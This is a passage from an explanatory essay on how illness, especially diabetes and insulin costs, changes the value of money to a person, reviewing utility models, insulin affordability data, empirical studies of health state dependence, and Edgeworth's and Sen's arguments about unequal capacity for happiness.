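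The illness may impose a fixed cost, θ (theta), which Ana has to pay before she can buy what other people buy. Her utility is then ln(c − θ). *Income–Well-Being Gradient in Sickness and Health* (Kanninen, Böckerman and Suoniemi, 2025) allows for such a "fixed cost of sickness" when fitting a utility curve to German surveys of life satisfaction. If θ is $6,000, an extra dollar adds 1/(c − 6,000) for Ana and 1/c for Ben. These are equal when both have the same amount left after Ana's treatment, so she should get $23,000 and Ben $17,000. Any other shared curve on which marginal utility falls gives the same split, so we don't need to know η.

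Illness may also change how much Ana gets out of everything she buys. We can write her utility as (1 + φ) ln c, where φ (phi) is positive if money does more for her when she is ill and negative if it does less. De Donder, Lefebvre and colleagues (2026) explain in *Income Gradients in Health-State Dependence* why φ could be positive or negative. Ill people may get more than healthy people out of home deliveries, home modifications and paid care, but less out of travel and sports equipment. If φ is −0.1 and there is no fixed cost, the marginal utilities are equal when Ana has 0.9 times as much as Ben, so she should get about $18,950 and Ben about $21,050.

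A third possibility is that the illness makes Ana's life worse without changing what money does for her. For example, it might cause pain that no purchase relieves. Her utility is then ln c − d, where d is the utility she loses to the illness. An extra dollar doesn't change d, so d doesn't affect how much she gains from the dollar, and the best split is $20,000 each however large d is.

| How the illness affects Ana | Her utility | What a dollar does for Ana if both have $20,000 (Ben = 1) | Best split, Ana / Ben |
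|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cost of $6,000 | ln(c − 6,000) | 1.43 | $23,000 / $17,000 |
| Money does 10 percent less for her | 0.9 ln c | 0.90 | $18,950 / $21,050 |
| Money does 10 percent more for her | 1.1 ln c | 1.10 | $20,950 / $19,050 |
| Lower utility at every income | ln c − d | 1.00 | $20,000 / $20,000 |

It is easy to confuse a fixed cost with a drop in utility. If Ana has $20,000, a fixed cost of $6,000 leaves her with a utility of ln 14,000, and a drop of 0.357 leaves her with almost exactly the same number. In both cases she would give up $6,000 a year to be rid of the illness. But with the fixed cost, an extra dollar does 1.43 times as much for her as for Ben, and with the drop it does the same for both. So even if we knew exactly how much worse off the illness makes her, we still wouldn't know whether she gains more from a dollar. (The confusion matters much less to a planner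 who wants to make the worse-off person as well off as possible. That planner would give Ana $23,000 with the fixed cost and about $23,500 with the drop.)

Both effects can occur together. If Ana has the fixed cost of $6,000 and φ is −0.1, she should get about $22,100 of the $40,000, which is more than half. But if she and Ben had $160,000 to share, she should get about $78,950, which is less than half. The treatment costs the same in both cases, so it matters less when there is more money, while φ lowers the value of every dollar by the same percentage. So we can't tell whether somebody should get more money or less just from knowing that they are ill. The answer depends on the sizes of θ and φ, and economists disagree even about whether φ is positive.

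A negative φ also makes it harder to say what would compensate someone for being ill. De Donder and colleagues define a *health equivalence scale*, which is the factor by which a sick person's income must change for them to get as much utility from consumption as a healthy person does. For somebody who consumes c, the factor is

c^(−φ/(1+φ)).

With φ at −0.1 and consumption of €20,000, Ana would need about three times as much money as Ben to get the same utility from it. However, total utility is highest when she gets slightly less than he does.

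I wouldn't put much weight on the factor of three, because it depends on the unit of money. If we count in thousands of euros, c is 20 instead of 20,000 and the factor falls to about 1.4. The best split of a sum doesn't change with the unit, since it depends only on marginal utilities.

### Ten people and forty units of medicine

So far we have assumed that every dollar does some good once Ana has paid for her treatment. But treatment may do little or nothing until the patient has enough of it. Frankfurt used such a case to argue against equal shares. Ten people each need at least five units of a medicine to live, but there are only forty units. If we share it equally, each person gets four units and all ten die, whereas if we give five units each to eight of them, those eight live.

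This case is consistent with the same-curve assumption, since everyone in it has the same curve. Equal shares are disastrous because marginal utility doesn't fall. Each person's first four units do nothing, and the fifth saves their life. The case also depends on the medicine being scarce, since fifty units shared equally would save everyone. We could still treat people equally in one respect by drawing lots for the eight doses, which would give each person a four in five chance of living.

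Insulin fits the example only partly. Someone with type 1 diabetes who takes none can become dangerously ill within days, but someone who takes four-fifths of what they need may get by for a long time while high blood sugar gradually damages their eyes, kidneys and nerves. If the first part of the dose does the most good, giving ten diabetics four-fifths of a dose each could be better than giving eight a full dose and two nothing. To choose, we would have to know how the harm changes with the dose, and the better choice could differ between a week's shortage and a year's.

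### What insulin costs and who goes without it

Bernoulli wrote that a thing's price is the same for everyone, while its utility depends on the person's circumstances. In the United States, the price a patient pays for insulin depends on circumstances too, mainly on insurance. Murphy, Smith and colleagues, in *The Changing Insulin Affordability Landscape*, a report from the US health department, give these averages for a month's supply, adjusted for inflation:

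| How people paid | 2018 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | $39.13 | $18.26 |
| Medicare, the public programme mainly for people over 65 | $42.79 | $12.04 |
| Cash or an assistance programme | $212.81 | $70.93 |

Medicare has the lowest of these averages, and patients pay cash for only about 2 percent of prescriptions. Manufacturers also announced in 2023 that they would cut the list prices of several leading insulins by 70 percent or more, and then did so. Since February 2026, a government website called TrumpRx has directed people to several insulins at $35 a month or less.

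A privately insured person pays $18.26 a month for insulin, or about $219 a year. If that were Ana's only expense, θ would be $219, and she should get about $20,110 of the $40,000. At the average cash price, θ would be about $851 and she should get about $20,430. The $6,000 in our example is much too high for insulin alone, but it isn't absurd for someone who has to pay for most of their own care. Giannouchos and colleagues cite an average of $800 a month for all the medical costs of type 1 diabetes, which is $9,600 a year.

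Averages can also hide people who pay a lot. The American Diabetes Association's *Nearly 40 Percent of Insulin Users Polled Pay More Than $150* (2026) reports a June poll in which 72 percent of respondents who relied on insulin paid more than $35 a month. This is hard to reconcile with the government's averages. The association is campaigning for a price cap, and the health department has reason to advertise the government's success. Fewer than 3 percent of American adults use insulin, so a representative sample of 1,527 adults, the number polled, would include only about 40 insulin users. With so few, the title's figure of nearly 40 percent could easily be off by 15 points. But averages based on insurance claims leave out prescriptions that people never filled because they cost too much.

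Some people respond to the price by *rationing*, which means skipping doses, taking less than they need or putting off buying more. In a 2021 national survey described in the American College of Physicians' *More than 15% of U.S. insulin users had to ration* (2022), 16.5 percent of adult insulin users had rationed insulin in the past year to save money. According to The Hospitalist, the rate was nearly a third among uninsured people and nearly a fifth among those with private insurance. In *Out-of-pocket expenses and rationing of insulin and diabetes supplies*, a 2022 international survey of 1,008 people, 19.5 percent had rationed insulin. The rate was 56 percent in low-income countries.

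It isn't clear that lower prices have reduced insulin rationing much. In *Insulin Rationing Persists Despite Policy Changes*, Khan, Rahman and colleagues asked the same questions of patients at a Yale diabetes clinic in 2017 and 2024. In 2017, 51 of 199 patients had rationed insulin because of its cost, compared with 48 of 199 in 2024. One clinic can't represent the whole country, and other evidence is more encouraging. In *Trends in delaying and forgoing medical care due to cost*, Casagrande and Lawrence (2025) found that the share of American adults under 65 with diabetes who delayed medical care because of cost fell from 18.1 percent in 2009–2010 to 10.6 percent in 2022–2023.

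Our fixed-cost formula assumes that Ana always pays for her full treatment first. If she rations her insulin to pay the rent, she may spend an extra dollar on insulin. The dollar's value to her then includes some protection from illness, and u′(c − θ) may badly understate that value.

The most immediate danger of having too little insulin is *diabetic ketoacidosis*, in which the body breaks down fat for energy and the resulting acids, called ketones, build up in the blood. Umpierrez, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Hyperglycaemic crises in adults with diabetes*, report that missed insulin sets off between 41 and 60 percent of adult cases in the United States. Not all of these cases are due to cost, because people also miss insulin for psychological reasons. American hospitals charge between $21,215 and $36,600 for each admission. The lower figure is about what the average cash buyer pays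 for 25 years of insulin.

Among Americans hospitalized with ketoacidosis, about 0.2 percent of those with type 1 diabetes and 1 percent of those with type 2 die in the hospital. In sub-Saharan Africa, the figure has ranged from 26 to 41 percent. Patients discharged after an episode are 13 times as likely to die in the following year as other people their age.

Colorado provides some evidence about what happens when insulin gets cheaper. In January 2020, it became the first state to limit what insured patients pay for insulin, at $100 a month for each prescription. Giannouchos and colleagues followed 1,629 people with type 1 diabetes and compared those whose insurance the law covered with those whose insurance it did not. Among people who had paid $100 or more for a month's insulin at least once before the law, the share of days they had insulin rose by 10 percentage points for the long-acting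 kind and 13 points for the mealtime kind, relative to the comparison group. Their claims for complications fell by 30 percent. People who had always paid less than $100 had no such fall.

We would expect this if money does the most good where a need is unmet, but the evidence isn't strong. Before statistical adjustment, monthly claims for complications in the high-spending group fell only from 0.28 to 0.25 per person. In the comparison group they rose from 0.16 to 0.21, and that rise accounts for more than half of the apparent benefit. The pandemic also began early that year, and studies of caps elsewhere have found little or no change in how much insulin people use.

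### What insurance does to the fixed cost

Suppose Ana and Ben each have $20,000, Ana's treatment costs $6,000, and each of them pays $3,000 into a fund that covers it. Each then has $17,000 left, the same as if Ana had received $23,000 and paid for her own treatment while Ben had received $17,000. Full insurance reduces θ to zero, so an extra dollar does as much good for Ana as for Ben unless the illness has other effects. A planner who gave Ana a further $6,000 because she has diabetes would be counting the same need twice.

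Insurance doesn't change φ. If φ is −0.1 and the fund pays for Ana's treatment, the best split of the remaining $34,000 gives her about $16,100 and Ben about $17,900. So φ matters most where people are well insured. De Donder and colleagues leave medical costs out of their model because public insurance pays for most treatment in Europe.

American price caps remove only part of θ. Since 2023, people on Medicare have paid no more than $35 a month for each insulin their drug plan covers, but Khan and colleagues point out that somebody who uses two kinds may pay twice that. According to Murphy and colleagues, 29 states and Washington, DC, cap what people with private insurance pay. The state laws don't apply to most plans that employers fund themselves, and in 2024 self-funded plans covered 63 percent of workers with employer insurance. A bill before Congress would extend a $35 cap to private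 insurance. Etzel (2026) reported in July, in *Hospital transparency and insulin price cap bills advance to Senate floor*, that the Senate health committee had approved it.

People with diabetes also have to pay for needles, sensors and pump parts. In *Patient-reported affordability of insulin and diabetes supplies*, Ghule, Schmutz and colleagues (2026) surveyed people in Utah whose insurance was subject to a $30 monthly cap. Half had cut back on insulin or changed it because of cost, and 45 percent had paid more than $100 for supplies in the previous month. Only 31 percent said they had paid $30 or less for insulin, and the researchers couldn't tell why the others had paid more. These figures probably exaggerate the problem, because only 173 of the 4,897 people invited were eligible and completed the survey, and people who were struggling had more reason to answer. But anyone who spends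 $100 a month on supplies still has a fixed cost of $1,200 a year, even if their insulin is free.

When patients pay less for insulin, someone else has to cover the difference. Murphy and colleagues think the Medicare cap probably raised premiums. In our example, Ben covers the cost openly with his $3,000. To judge whether that is a good use of his money, we have to compare what he loses with what Ana gains. Insurance also transfers money between people, so judging it requires the same kind of comparison.

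### One curve for money and health together

Someone who wants to keep the same-curve assumption can reply that Ana and Ben do share a curve, but that it depends on health as well as money. Let s be 1 for a person who is ill and 0 for a person who is healthy. We can then combine a fixed cost, a multiplier and a drop in level in one function:

U(c, s) = (1 + φs) ln(c − θs) − ds.

De Donder and colleagues use this function without the θ. In their model, people start with different incomes but are otherwise identical, and any of them may fall ill later. If Ben developed diabetes, he would gain as much from an extra dollar as Ana does at the same income. Likewise, any man 2,000 ducats short of his ransom might value the money as the prisoner does. Harsanyi's similarity postulate is a more general version of this idea.

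The reply explains why Ana and Ben gain different amounts, and doctors can check the explanation by testing their blood. But the argument for equal shares now applies only to people with the same health. To divide money between a diabetic and a healthy person, we need values for θ and φ. A poorer person also does not always gain more from an extra dollar than a richer one.

We would also need to know much more about each person. Ten yes-or-no circumstances can combine in 1,024 ways, each with its own curve for money. Some of these facts are hard to find out. Khan and colleagues report that four in five of the patients who rationed insulin at the Yale clinic in 2024 hadn't discussed it with their clinician. A government office is therefore unlikely to know about it.

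The value of that knowledge depends on θ. Suppose a planner knows that either Ana or Ben has a fixed cost θ of $6,000 but can't tell which. By Lerner's argument, the planner should give each of them $20,000. The ill person has $14,000 left after treatment and the healthy one has $20,000, which produces the same total utility as $16,733 each. A planner who knew which one was ill could leave each with $17,000. Finding out is worth up to $267 per person, or about $530 in total. If θ were only $219, it would be worth about 60 cents in total.

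Where insulin is cheap and everyone who needs it buys it, adjusting people's incomes for diabetes is hardly worth the administrative work. This no longer holds if someone who needs insulin goes without it, because they could lose their health or their life. Making sure they get insulin is then much better than working out how much extra income they should have, and a pharmacist needs only a prescription to supply it.

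The reply can also become empty, because any difference between people can be counted as a circumstance. If Ana and Ben were both healthy and still gained different amounts from a dollar, we could add their temperaments to the list, and then anything else needed to make the function fit. Robbins's Brahmin could agree that everyone shares one function and still claim ten times the happiness, by counting caste as a circumstance that multiplies it. To say anything definite, defenders of a shared function have to state in advance which circumstances count and how each changes the value of money. For diabetes, we can work out most of θ from pharmacy and medical bills, but we have no such record of φ.

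## Whether illness raises or lowers the value of money

Economists call the multiplier φ *health state dependence*. It is positive if a dollar spent on ordinary things benefits people more when they are ill, and negative if it benefits them less. Researchers have to infer φ from what healthy and sick people say about their lives, or from how they spend their money.

The basic test compares how steeply well-being rises with income among healthy and sick people. Suppose healthy people with incomes of $20,000 rate their lives at 6 on average and those with $80,000 at 7, while sick people with the same incomes give average ratings of 5 and 5.8. The average rating is 1 point higher at the higher income among the healthy but only 0.8 points higher among the sick, so φ is −0.2.

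By the same numbers, illness lowers well-being by 1 point in the poorer group and 1.2 points in the richer group. If the drop were the same in both groups, φ would be zero, however large the drop was. So on this test a negative φ means that richer people lose more well-being than poorer people when they fall ill.

As with other happiness surveys, following the same people over time improves the test, because researchers can see how far each person's rating falls when they become ill. But they still have to compare the drops in rich and poor people's ratings, which may differ for reasons other than income. Kools (2018), in *Essays on wealth, health, and data collection*, gives the example of a professor who has moved far away for work and a carpenter who lives near family. If both become too ill to travel, the professor loses more company. That would look like a negative φ, although it has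 nothing to do with what money buys.

### Bad years and chronic diseases

Finkelstein, Luttmer and Notowidigdo (2013), in *What Good Is Wealth Without Health?*, ran this kind of test on older Americans who were no longer working, so illness couldn't reduce their wages. They mainly measured well-being by whether people said they had been happy for much of the past week, and health by the number of chronic diseases. An increase of one standard deviation in that number was associated with a fall in marginal utility of 10 to 25 percent from its level with no chronic disease. If Ana had no fixed cost, a fall of that size would put her best share of the $40,000 between about $17,100 and $18,900.

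Kanninen and colleagues found the opposite among German workers. They compared the life satisfaction of nearly 7,000 people in years when they had been off sick for more than six weeks and in years when they had not. People were about 0.3 points less satisfied (out of 10) in their sick years, but their satisfaction rose faster with income. The best-fitting curve included a fixed cost of sickness of about €4,900 a year. On that curve, an extra euro raises a sick person's satisfaction about 23 percent more than a healthy person's if both have €20,000, and about 17 percent more if both have €47,000, which is close to the average.

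Germans have extensive health insurance, so medical bills probably don't account for most of the €4,900. Some of it may be the cost of taxis or help at home, but the figure is the value that makes the curve fit, not a total of what these people spent.

The result is also fragile. When Kanninen and colleagues defined illness as disability instead of sick leave, the fixed cost became negative, so extra money was worth less to disabled people. When they fitted a simpler logarithmic model to the sick-leave data, the effect was slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero. In most cases, the result lost significance when they converted the 0-to-10 answers to yes or no, like the answers to the American question about happiness.

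### Making ends meet

A person's rating of their whole life reflects all the effects of illness, including pain and lost company. Kools and the economist Marike Knoef used a narrower question about how easily a household can make ends meet. Suppose Ana answers "fairly easily", then falls ill and answers "with some difficulty", although her income hasn't changed. If insurance pays for her treatment, she must now need or want more from the same income.

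The health equivalence scale is the factor by which a person's income must change after an illness to keep their material well-being the same. It leaves out the misery of being ill, which money may not relieve.

Kools and Knoef followed almost 11,000 retired people aged 65 and over in 15 European countries. They counted people as ill if they had trouble with everyday activities such as dressing or bathing. People who developed such trouble needed 13.3 percent more income to make ends meet as easily as before, with a margin of error from about 4 to 22 percent.

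To get from the scale to φ, they assumed an isoelastic utility function u and looked for the φ that satisfies

(1 + φ) u(μc) = u(c), which gives φ = μ^(η−1) − 1,

where c is consumption, μ is the health equivalence scale and η is the elasticity of marginal utility. They set η at 3, so φ is 1.133² − 1, or 0.284. In other words, an extra euro does 28 percent more for somebody who is ill. But 3 is a high value for η. At 1.61, the average in the large meta-analysis of estimates, φ would be only 0.08, and at the 1.26 that Layard's team found in happiness surveys it would be 0.03. The 13.3 percent comes from the survey, but the 28 percent depends heavily on the choice of η.

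### The same scale with the opposite sign

De Donder and colleagues used later rounds of the same European survey, with nearly 18,000 people, and allowed the scale to vary with income. It averaged 1.02 for people who had trouble with everyday activities, 1.10 for those with at least two chronic diseases and 1.18 for those who rated their own health as fair or poor. In each group it was highest for the poorest people and fell as income rose, dropping below 1 at about €18,000, €27,000 and €45,000 respectively. They concluded that illness lowers marginal utility at low incomes and raises it at the very highest incomes.

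Kools and Knoef, however, treated a scale above 1 as evidence that illness *raises* marginal utility. The two teams disagree because their utility functions have different zero points. With η at 3, utility is −1/(2c²), which is always negative. Multiplying it by 1.284 makes it more negative, so a sick person needs extra money to reach the same level. De Donder and colleagues used ln c with c in euros, which is positive for anyone who has more than one euro. Multiplying that by a number above 1 increases it, so a sick person needs less money.

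The zero point doesn't change what an extra euro does, but it determines the income at which illness makes no material difference. For Kools and Knoef, this happens only as income grows without limit. For De Donder and colleagues, it happens at one euro a year, and only because they measured income in euros. Kools and Knoef's choice seems better, since someone with unlimited money could buy whatever help they needed.

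We could also interpret the answers without choosing a zero. People may say they struggle to make ends meet when an extra euro matters a lot to them. If so, two people who give the same answer have the same marginal utility, and anyone who needs more money to make ends meet after falling ill has a higher marginal utility than before at the same income. Or the answers might measure utility itself. De Donder and colleagues fitted an equation in which the ease of making ends meet rises faster with income among sick people than among healthy ones, by 9 percent for people who have trouble with everyday activities and 17 percent for people with chronic diseases. They acknowledge that this points to a higher marginal utility of income in poor health.

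| What the answers stand for | Value of an extra euro to a poorer person who falls ill | Value of an extra euro to a very rich person who falls ill |
|---|---|---|
| Utility from consumption, as ln c in euros (De Donder and colleagues) | Falls | Rises |
| How much the next euro matters | Rises | Falls |
| Utility itself | Rises | Rises |

We can't tell from the survey which of these the respondents had in mind. Even on De Donder and colleagues' reading, the effect is tiny, with an average φ of −0.01 for chronic diseases and very close to zero for trouble with everyday activities.

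Their finding about compensation is more useful because it doesn't depend on the sign of φ. According to their equation, someone on €10,000 who develops several chronic diseases needs about 16 percent more income to make ends meet as easily as before, while someone on €27,000 needs no extra income. A fixed cost of illness would produce much of this pattern, since €1,500, for example, is 15 percent of €10,000 but less than 6 percent of €27,000, but it wouldn't explain why the richest people seem to need less money when they are ill.

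### What sick people stop buying

If illness makes ordinary spending less worthwhile, people should spend less when they are ill even if they can afford as much as before. But illness can also leave them with less money, and the two effects are hard to tell apart. *Old Age Risks, Consumption, and Insurance* (Blundell, Borella and colleagues, 2024) separates them by treating a medical bill as a loss of income. A $1,000 hospital bill should reduce a person's other spending as much as losing $1,000 of income would, unless the illness also changes how much they enjoy what they buy.

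Blundell and colleagues studied Americans over 65. When income temporarily fell by 10 percent, people cut their spending by about 1.3 percent. When health temporarily worsened by one standard deviation, they cut it by 2.4 percent and paid 7 percent more in medical costs. These costs were small to begin with, so they explained only 1.7 percent of the cut in spending. Blundell and colleagues attributed the other 98.3 percent to lower marginal utility. The poorest fifth of households cut their spending by 5.6 percent, and medical costs explained 5.9 percent of that cut.

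What people stopped buying supports this explanation. After losing income, they cut back on necessities such as food and utilities as well as on luxuries. After falling ill, they cut back only on luxuries, such as leisure activities. (De Donder and colleagues say in one place that Blundell's team found that illness can raise marginal utility, and in another that it lowers it. The paper itself is clear that bad health shocks lower it.)

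There are two reasons to be careful with this result. The researchers left out people on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for Americans with low incomes, who made up almost a tenth of the observations. They also studied health problems that people recover from within about two years. Someone who cancels a holiday while ill may take it after recovering, in which case the money is still worth as much to them, only later.

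Leive and Sun (2025), in *Fit to consume*, studied lasting illness using a monthly survey of people in Singapore, mostly in their fifties and sixties, from 2015 to 2019. They combined seven chronic conditions, including diabetes, into an index of how likely a person was to be in good health. When the index fell by one standard deviation, people spent about 1.5 percent less, particularly on food, eating out and holidays. People with little in their medical savings accounts cut spending about as much as people with a lot, so medical bills were probably not the main reason.

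Leive and Sun translated spending into utility using an average η of 2.85, which they estimated by asking people about imaginary gambles with their income. They calculated that marginal utility is 3.5 percent higher when health is one standard deviation better, and 27 percent higher at the top of the health index than at the bottom. A lower η would make these figures smaller.

Among people who had spent similar amounts on lottery tickets, Leive and Sun found that winnings raised life satisfaction more than twice as much in the healthier half of their sample as in the less healthy half. The margins of error overlap, but the difference is in the same direction as in the spending data. Russo fitted a model of lifetime saving to American data and also found that bad health reduces the marginal utility of consumption.

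### Why the signs differ

| Researchers | People | Measure of illness | Evidence about utility | What illness does to the value of money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finkelstein and colleagues | Older Americans | Number of chronic diseases | Happiness | Lowers it by 10–25% per standard deviation |
| Kanninen and colleagues | German workers | More than six weeks off sick in a year | Life satisfaction | Raises it, with a fixed cost of about €4,900 a year |
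| Kools and Knoef | Retired Europeans | Trouble with everyday activities | Making ends meet | Raises it by 28% if η is 3 |
| De Donder and colleagues | Retired Europeans | Everyday activities, self-rated health, chronic diseases | Making ends meet | Lowers it slightly for most, raises it at the top (on their reading) |
| Blundell and colleagues | Americans over 65 | Temporary changes in health | Spending | Lowers it |
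| Leive and Sun | Singaporeans, mostly in their fifties and sixties | Index of seven chronic conditions | Spending, life satisfaction, lottery wins | Lowers it by 3.5% per standard deviation |

Uninsured medical costs, which act like Ana's fixed cost, don't seem to explain much of the positive result in Europe. In the smaller group for which Kools and Knoef knew what people had paid for their own care, accounting for those payments lowered φ only from 0.215 to 0.186. With so few people, though, neither number was statistically distinguishable from zero.

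Other costs of illness may matter more. Someone who can no longer clean the house may pay a cleaner, and Kools and Knoef count this as a reason marginal utility rises. In Ana's case we would count it as part of the fixed cost θ. For a retired person on €15,000, roughly the median in their sample, 13.3 percent is about €2,000 a year, which would pay for a fair amount of cleaning. Their positive φ could therefore mostly reflect a fixed cost.

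So it also matters whether researchers compare people with the same income or the same consumption. Suppose a sick man has €20,000 and pays €2,000 for taxis and a cleaner, which leaves €18,000 for everything else. If φ is zero, an extra euro does more for him than for a healthy man with €20,000, but no more than for a healthy man with €18,000. Studies that compare people by income can therefore give more positive results than studies that compare them by consumption. But Finkelstein and colleagues also used income and found a large negative effect.

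The kind of illness probably explains more. In the German data, sick leave and disability had opposite effects. In Europe, Kools and Knoef found that φ was positive for physical problems but −0.17 for worsening memory. They suggest that people whose minds are failing lose the will to plan activities, while people with bad knees still want to go out and have to pay more to do it. People with poor memories may also be less aware that they are short of money.

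A 2026 Canadian study by Achou and others, cited by De Donder and colleagues, found that extra money is worth more to people who need long-term care, especially those who get it at home. Someone at home can still spend money on comfort and company, while there is less to buy in a nursing home.

Financial satisfaction and life satisfaction could also give different answers, so Kools and Knoef applied Finkelstein's method to life satisfaction in their European data. For chronic diseases they got a φ of 0.19 per standard deviation, with a margin of error from −0.05 to 0.43. The figure for a comparable group of Americans was −0.14. They concluded that Europeans and Americans differ, perhaps because Europeans spend more on recreation and keep paying for it when they are ill. That may be right, but the European estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect, and the American estimate has a margin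 of error too.

The findings on luxuries are harder to reconcile. Blundell and colleagues found that sick people cut back on luxuries and little else. De Donder and colleagues report that Amo-Agyei found in 2025 that illness raises marginal utility, mainly for luxuries such as tourism and leisure. Both could be true of different people, since one patient may give up travelling while another pays to travel more comfortably. The average φ would then depend on how many patients of each kind are in the sample.

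### A dollar for someone who uses insulin

None of these estimates is specific to people who use insulin, but Leive and Sun's comes closest because diabetes is one of their seven conditions. Developing diabetes lowers Leive and Sun's health index by 0.2 to 0.25, more than one standard deviation. For somebody who starts in average health, the formula gives a φ of about −0.05. If Ana has no fixed cost, her best share of the $40,000 is then about $19,500.

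A small fixed cost can cancel this out. If φ is −0.05, a θ of $1,000 a year makes the best split exactly $20,000 each, so somebody who spends $1,200 a year on supplies should get slightly more than half. With Finkelstein's range of −0.1 to −0.25, equal shares would require a θ of $2,000 to $5,000. We therefore can't be sure whether a diabetic whose treatment is going well should get more or less than half, but if Leive and Sun are roughly right, the share should be close to half.

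All this assumes that Ana has her insulin. Most of the researchers studied people whose insurance covered most of their treatment, because they wanted to know how illness changes the value of everything else. We can learn very little from their estimates of φ about a person who can't pay for the treatment itself.

Suppose Ana has an income of $20,000 a year but has run out of both cash and insulin this month. She feels so ill that she gets 25 percent less out of everything else she buys. Spending an extra $71 on ordinary things would add 0.75 × 71/20,000, or about 0.0027, to her utility. It would add about 0.0036 for Ben, who is healthy and has the same income. But $71 is the average cash price of a month's insulin. If going without insulin for a month would be as bad for Ana as losing 5 percent of a year's income, buying it adds about 0.05 to her utility, or 14 times what Ben would gain.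 So φ can be strongly negative for Ana even though the next $71 raises her utility far more than his.

The insulin would also restore much of Ana's enjoyment of everything else, which the 0.05 doesn't include. The more untreated diabetes reduces what she gets from her other spending, the more she gains from insulin, and the less she gains from extra money she can't spend on it.

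## When people differ in how much they get out of money

Suppose someone else pays for Ana's insulin, and we have accounted for any other needs she has that Ben doesn't. A dollar may still add more to his utility than to hers at the same income, perhaps because he enjoys things more. Anyone who wants the largest total utility then has a reason to give Ben more money. Edgeworth accepted this conclusion and thought it justified much of the inequality around him.

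In *The Hedonical Calculus*, an 1879 essay reprinted in *Mathematical Psychics*, Edgeworth said that one person has more capacity for happiness than another if they get more pleasure both from the same amount of money and from the same increase. He imagined giving everyone just enough to bring their happiness up to zero, then handing out the rest a little at a time. The first increment goes to someone with the highest capacity. The next goes to another person with the same capacity, because the first person's marginal utility has fallen. Eventually these people have so much that someone with the next-highest capacity would gain more from an increment. Edgeworth concluded that people with equal capacity should get equal shares, but that otherwise "the more capable of pleasure shall have more means".

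He made an exception for famine, when he thought even people of unequal capacity should share equally, because refined pleasures can't make up for severe hunger. Not every utility curve implies this exception. If Ana's utility is ln y and Ben's is 2 ln y, total utility is largest when Ben gets twice as much as Ana, however little there is to share.

Edgeworth had poor grounds for thinking that some groups had more capacity for happiness. He believed that this capacity rose with evolution and passed from parents to children, and that people who enjoyed "higher" pleasures were usually capable of the most happiness. He used this to defend higher pay for talented people, and quoted Tennyson's line that "Woman is the lesser man" to explain why men had more. He suggested giving extra votes to people with more capacity. He also calculated that, for the sake of later generations, everyone below a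 certain capacity should have no children, though he thought no one should act on this without great scientific certainty.

He offered no measurements of anyone's happiness. He wrote of "supposed differences of capacity", and admitted that his account of women relied on existing opinions, "whether true or false". He also thought existing institutions were a first approximation to the best ones. But if we infer from aristocrats' greater privileges that they have more capacity, we can't then use that capacity to justify the privileges.

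The evidence about classes and sexes is bad, but individuals may still differ in how much they get out of money. If they do, anyone who aims to maximise total utility must accept Edgeworth's conclusion, so his strongest critics questioned that aim.

### Less utility, and then less money

Suppose Ana has a disability that means she gets half as much utility as Ben from any income. In his 1979 lecture, Sen pointed out that maximising total utility would make her "doubly worse off", because she would receive a smaller income as well as getting less utility from the same income.

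For a worked example, let Ben's utility from an income of y be √y and Ana's be ½√y, and divide $40,000 between them.

| Aim | Ana's income | Ben's income | Ana's utility | Ben's utility | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest total utility | $8,000 | $32,000 | 45 | 179 | 224 |
| Equal incomes | $20,000 | $20,000 | 71 | 141 | 212 |
| Equal utility | $32,000 | $8,000 | 89 | 89 | 179 |

Ben has twice as much utility as Ana when their incomes are equal, and four times as much when their combined utility is largest. The square-root function makes the example harsher than necessary, because marginal utility falls slowly as income rises (η is ½). If η were 1.61 and each dollar added half as much utility for Ana as for Ben at the same income, she would get about $15,800, which is still less than Ben would get.

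Sen's *weak equity axiom* rules this out. As Sen (1974), in *Rawls versus Bentham*, states it, if one person is worse off than another whenever they have the same income, the best division must not give the first person less income than the second. To see the conflict, let Ana's utility be m times Ben's at every income, where m is between 0 and 1 and utility is positive. If Ana gets a and Ben gets b, the total is largest when

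u′(b) = m × u′(a).

So u′(b) is smaller than u′(a). Since marginal utility falls as income rises, b must be larger than a, which the axiom forbids.

Sen acknowledged that a disabled person may be worse off and yet gain more from the next dollar, as Ana does when she has to pay for treatment. The objection applies only to people who are worse off and also gain less from extra money. The studies of how illness changes the value of money suggest that such people exist, but none found that illness typically reduces that value by nearly half.

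The axiom is also too strong as a general rule. If money did a thousandth as much for Ana as for Ben, she would still have to get at least half of it, although nearly all of the benefit would be lost. (A version Sen published in 1973 would have required giving her more than half.) The philosopher James Griffin criticised the axiom for being so demanding, and Sen conceded that it was stronger than he needed. We can reject utilitarianism if we think only that being worse off gives a person *some* extra claim, which we can weigh against how much others would gain.

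A utilitarian could avoid the conflict by defining utility differently. If we think Ana has a stronger claim to a dollar, we could assign a higher marginal utility to her dollar and then maximise the total. Sen replied that this makes utilitarianism uncontroversial only by removing most of its content. The numbers would reflect how important we think each person's gain is, so we couldn't use them to measure how much the money helps.

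### The utility monster

The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined *utility monsters*, beings that gain enormously more from other people's sacrifices than those people lose. Barta (2021) quotes his complaint in *A Bestiary of Utility Monsters* that utilitarianism seems to require "that we all be sacrificed in the monster's maw".

The "pleasure machines" in Milton Friedman's attack on Lerner were less extreme than utility monsters, since their marginal utility could fall. Barta classifies monsters by how their marginal utility behaves. Suppose everyone else has utility ln y, and the monster gains 0.001 from every dollar, however many it already has. A person with less than $1,000 gains more than that from an extra dollar, so total utility is largest when everyone else has $1,000 and the monster gets the rest. For the total to be largest when the monster gets everything, it would have to gain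 more from its billionth dollar than a starving person gains from their first.

Derek Parfit doubted that the example had much force. The monster's life would have to be millions of times as good as that of anyone we know, and he thought we can't imagine such a life even dimly. Barta answers that a moral theory should cover possible beings as well as actual ones, and that somebody might one day create an artificial being of this kind. Parfit's point gives us a reason to distrust our reaction to the monster, but it doesn't apply to Sen's example, because we can easily imagine a disability that halves what someone gets from money.

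Other utilitarians question our intuitions about equality more generally. *The Equality Objection* (MacAskill, Meissner and Chappell, 2023) compares a society in which 1,000 people have a well-being of 45 with one in which 500 have 80 and 500 have 20. Many people prefer the first, although the second has a larger total. The paper suggests that we confuse well-being with money, which does less good the more of it we have. A unit of well-being is by definition worth the same to a person however much they already have.

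They translate the example into a choice between a society where everyone has an income of $13,500 and one where half of the people have $50,000 and the rest have $10,000. They think the unequal society no longer looks obviously worse. But these incomes match the original numbers only if η is about 2.6. On a logarithmic curve, a well-being of 45 corresponds to about $19,600, and an equal society at that income is considerably more attractive than one at $13,500.

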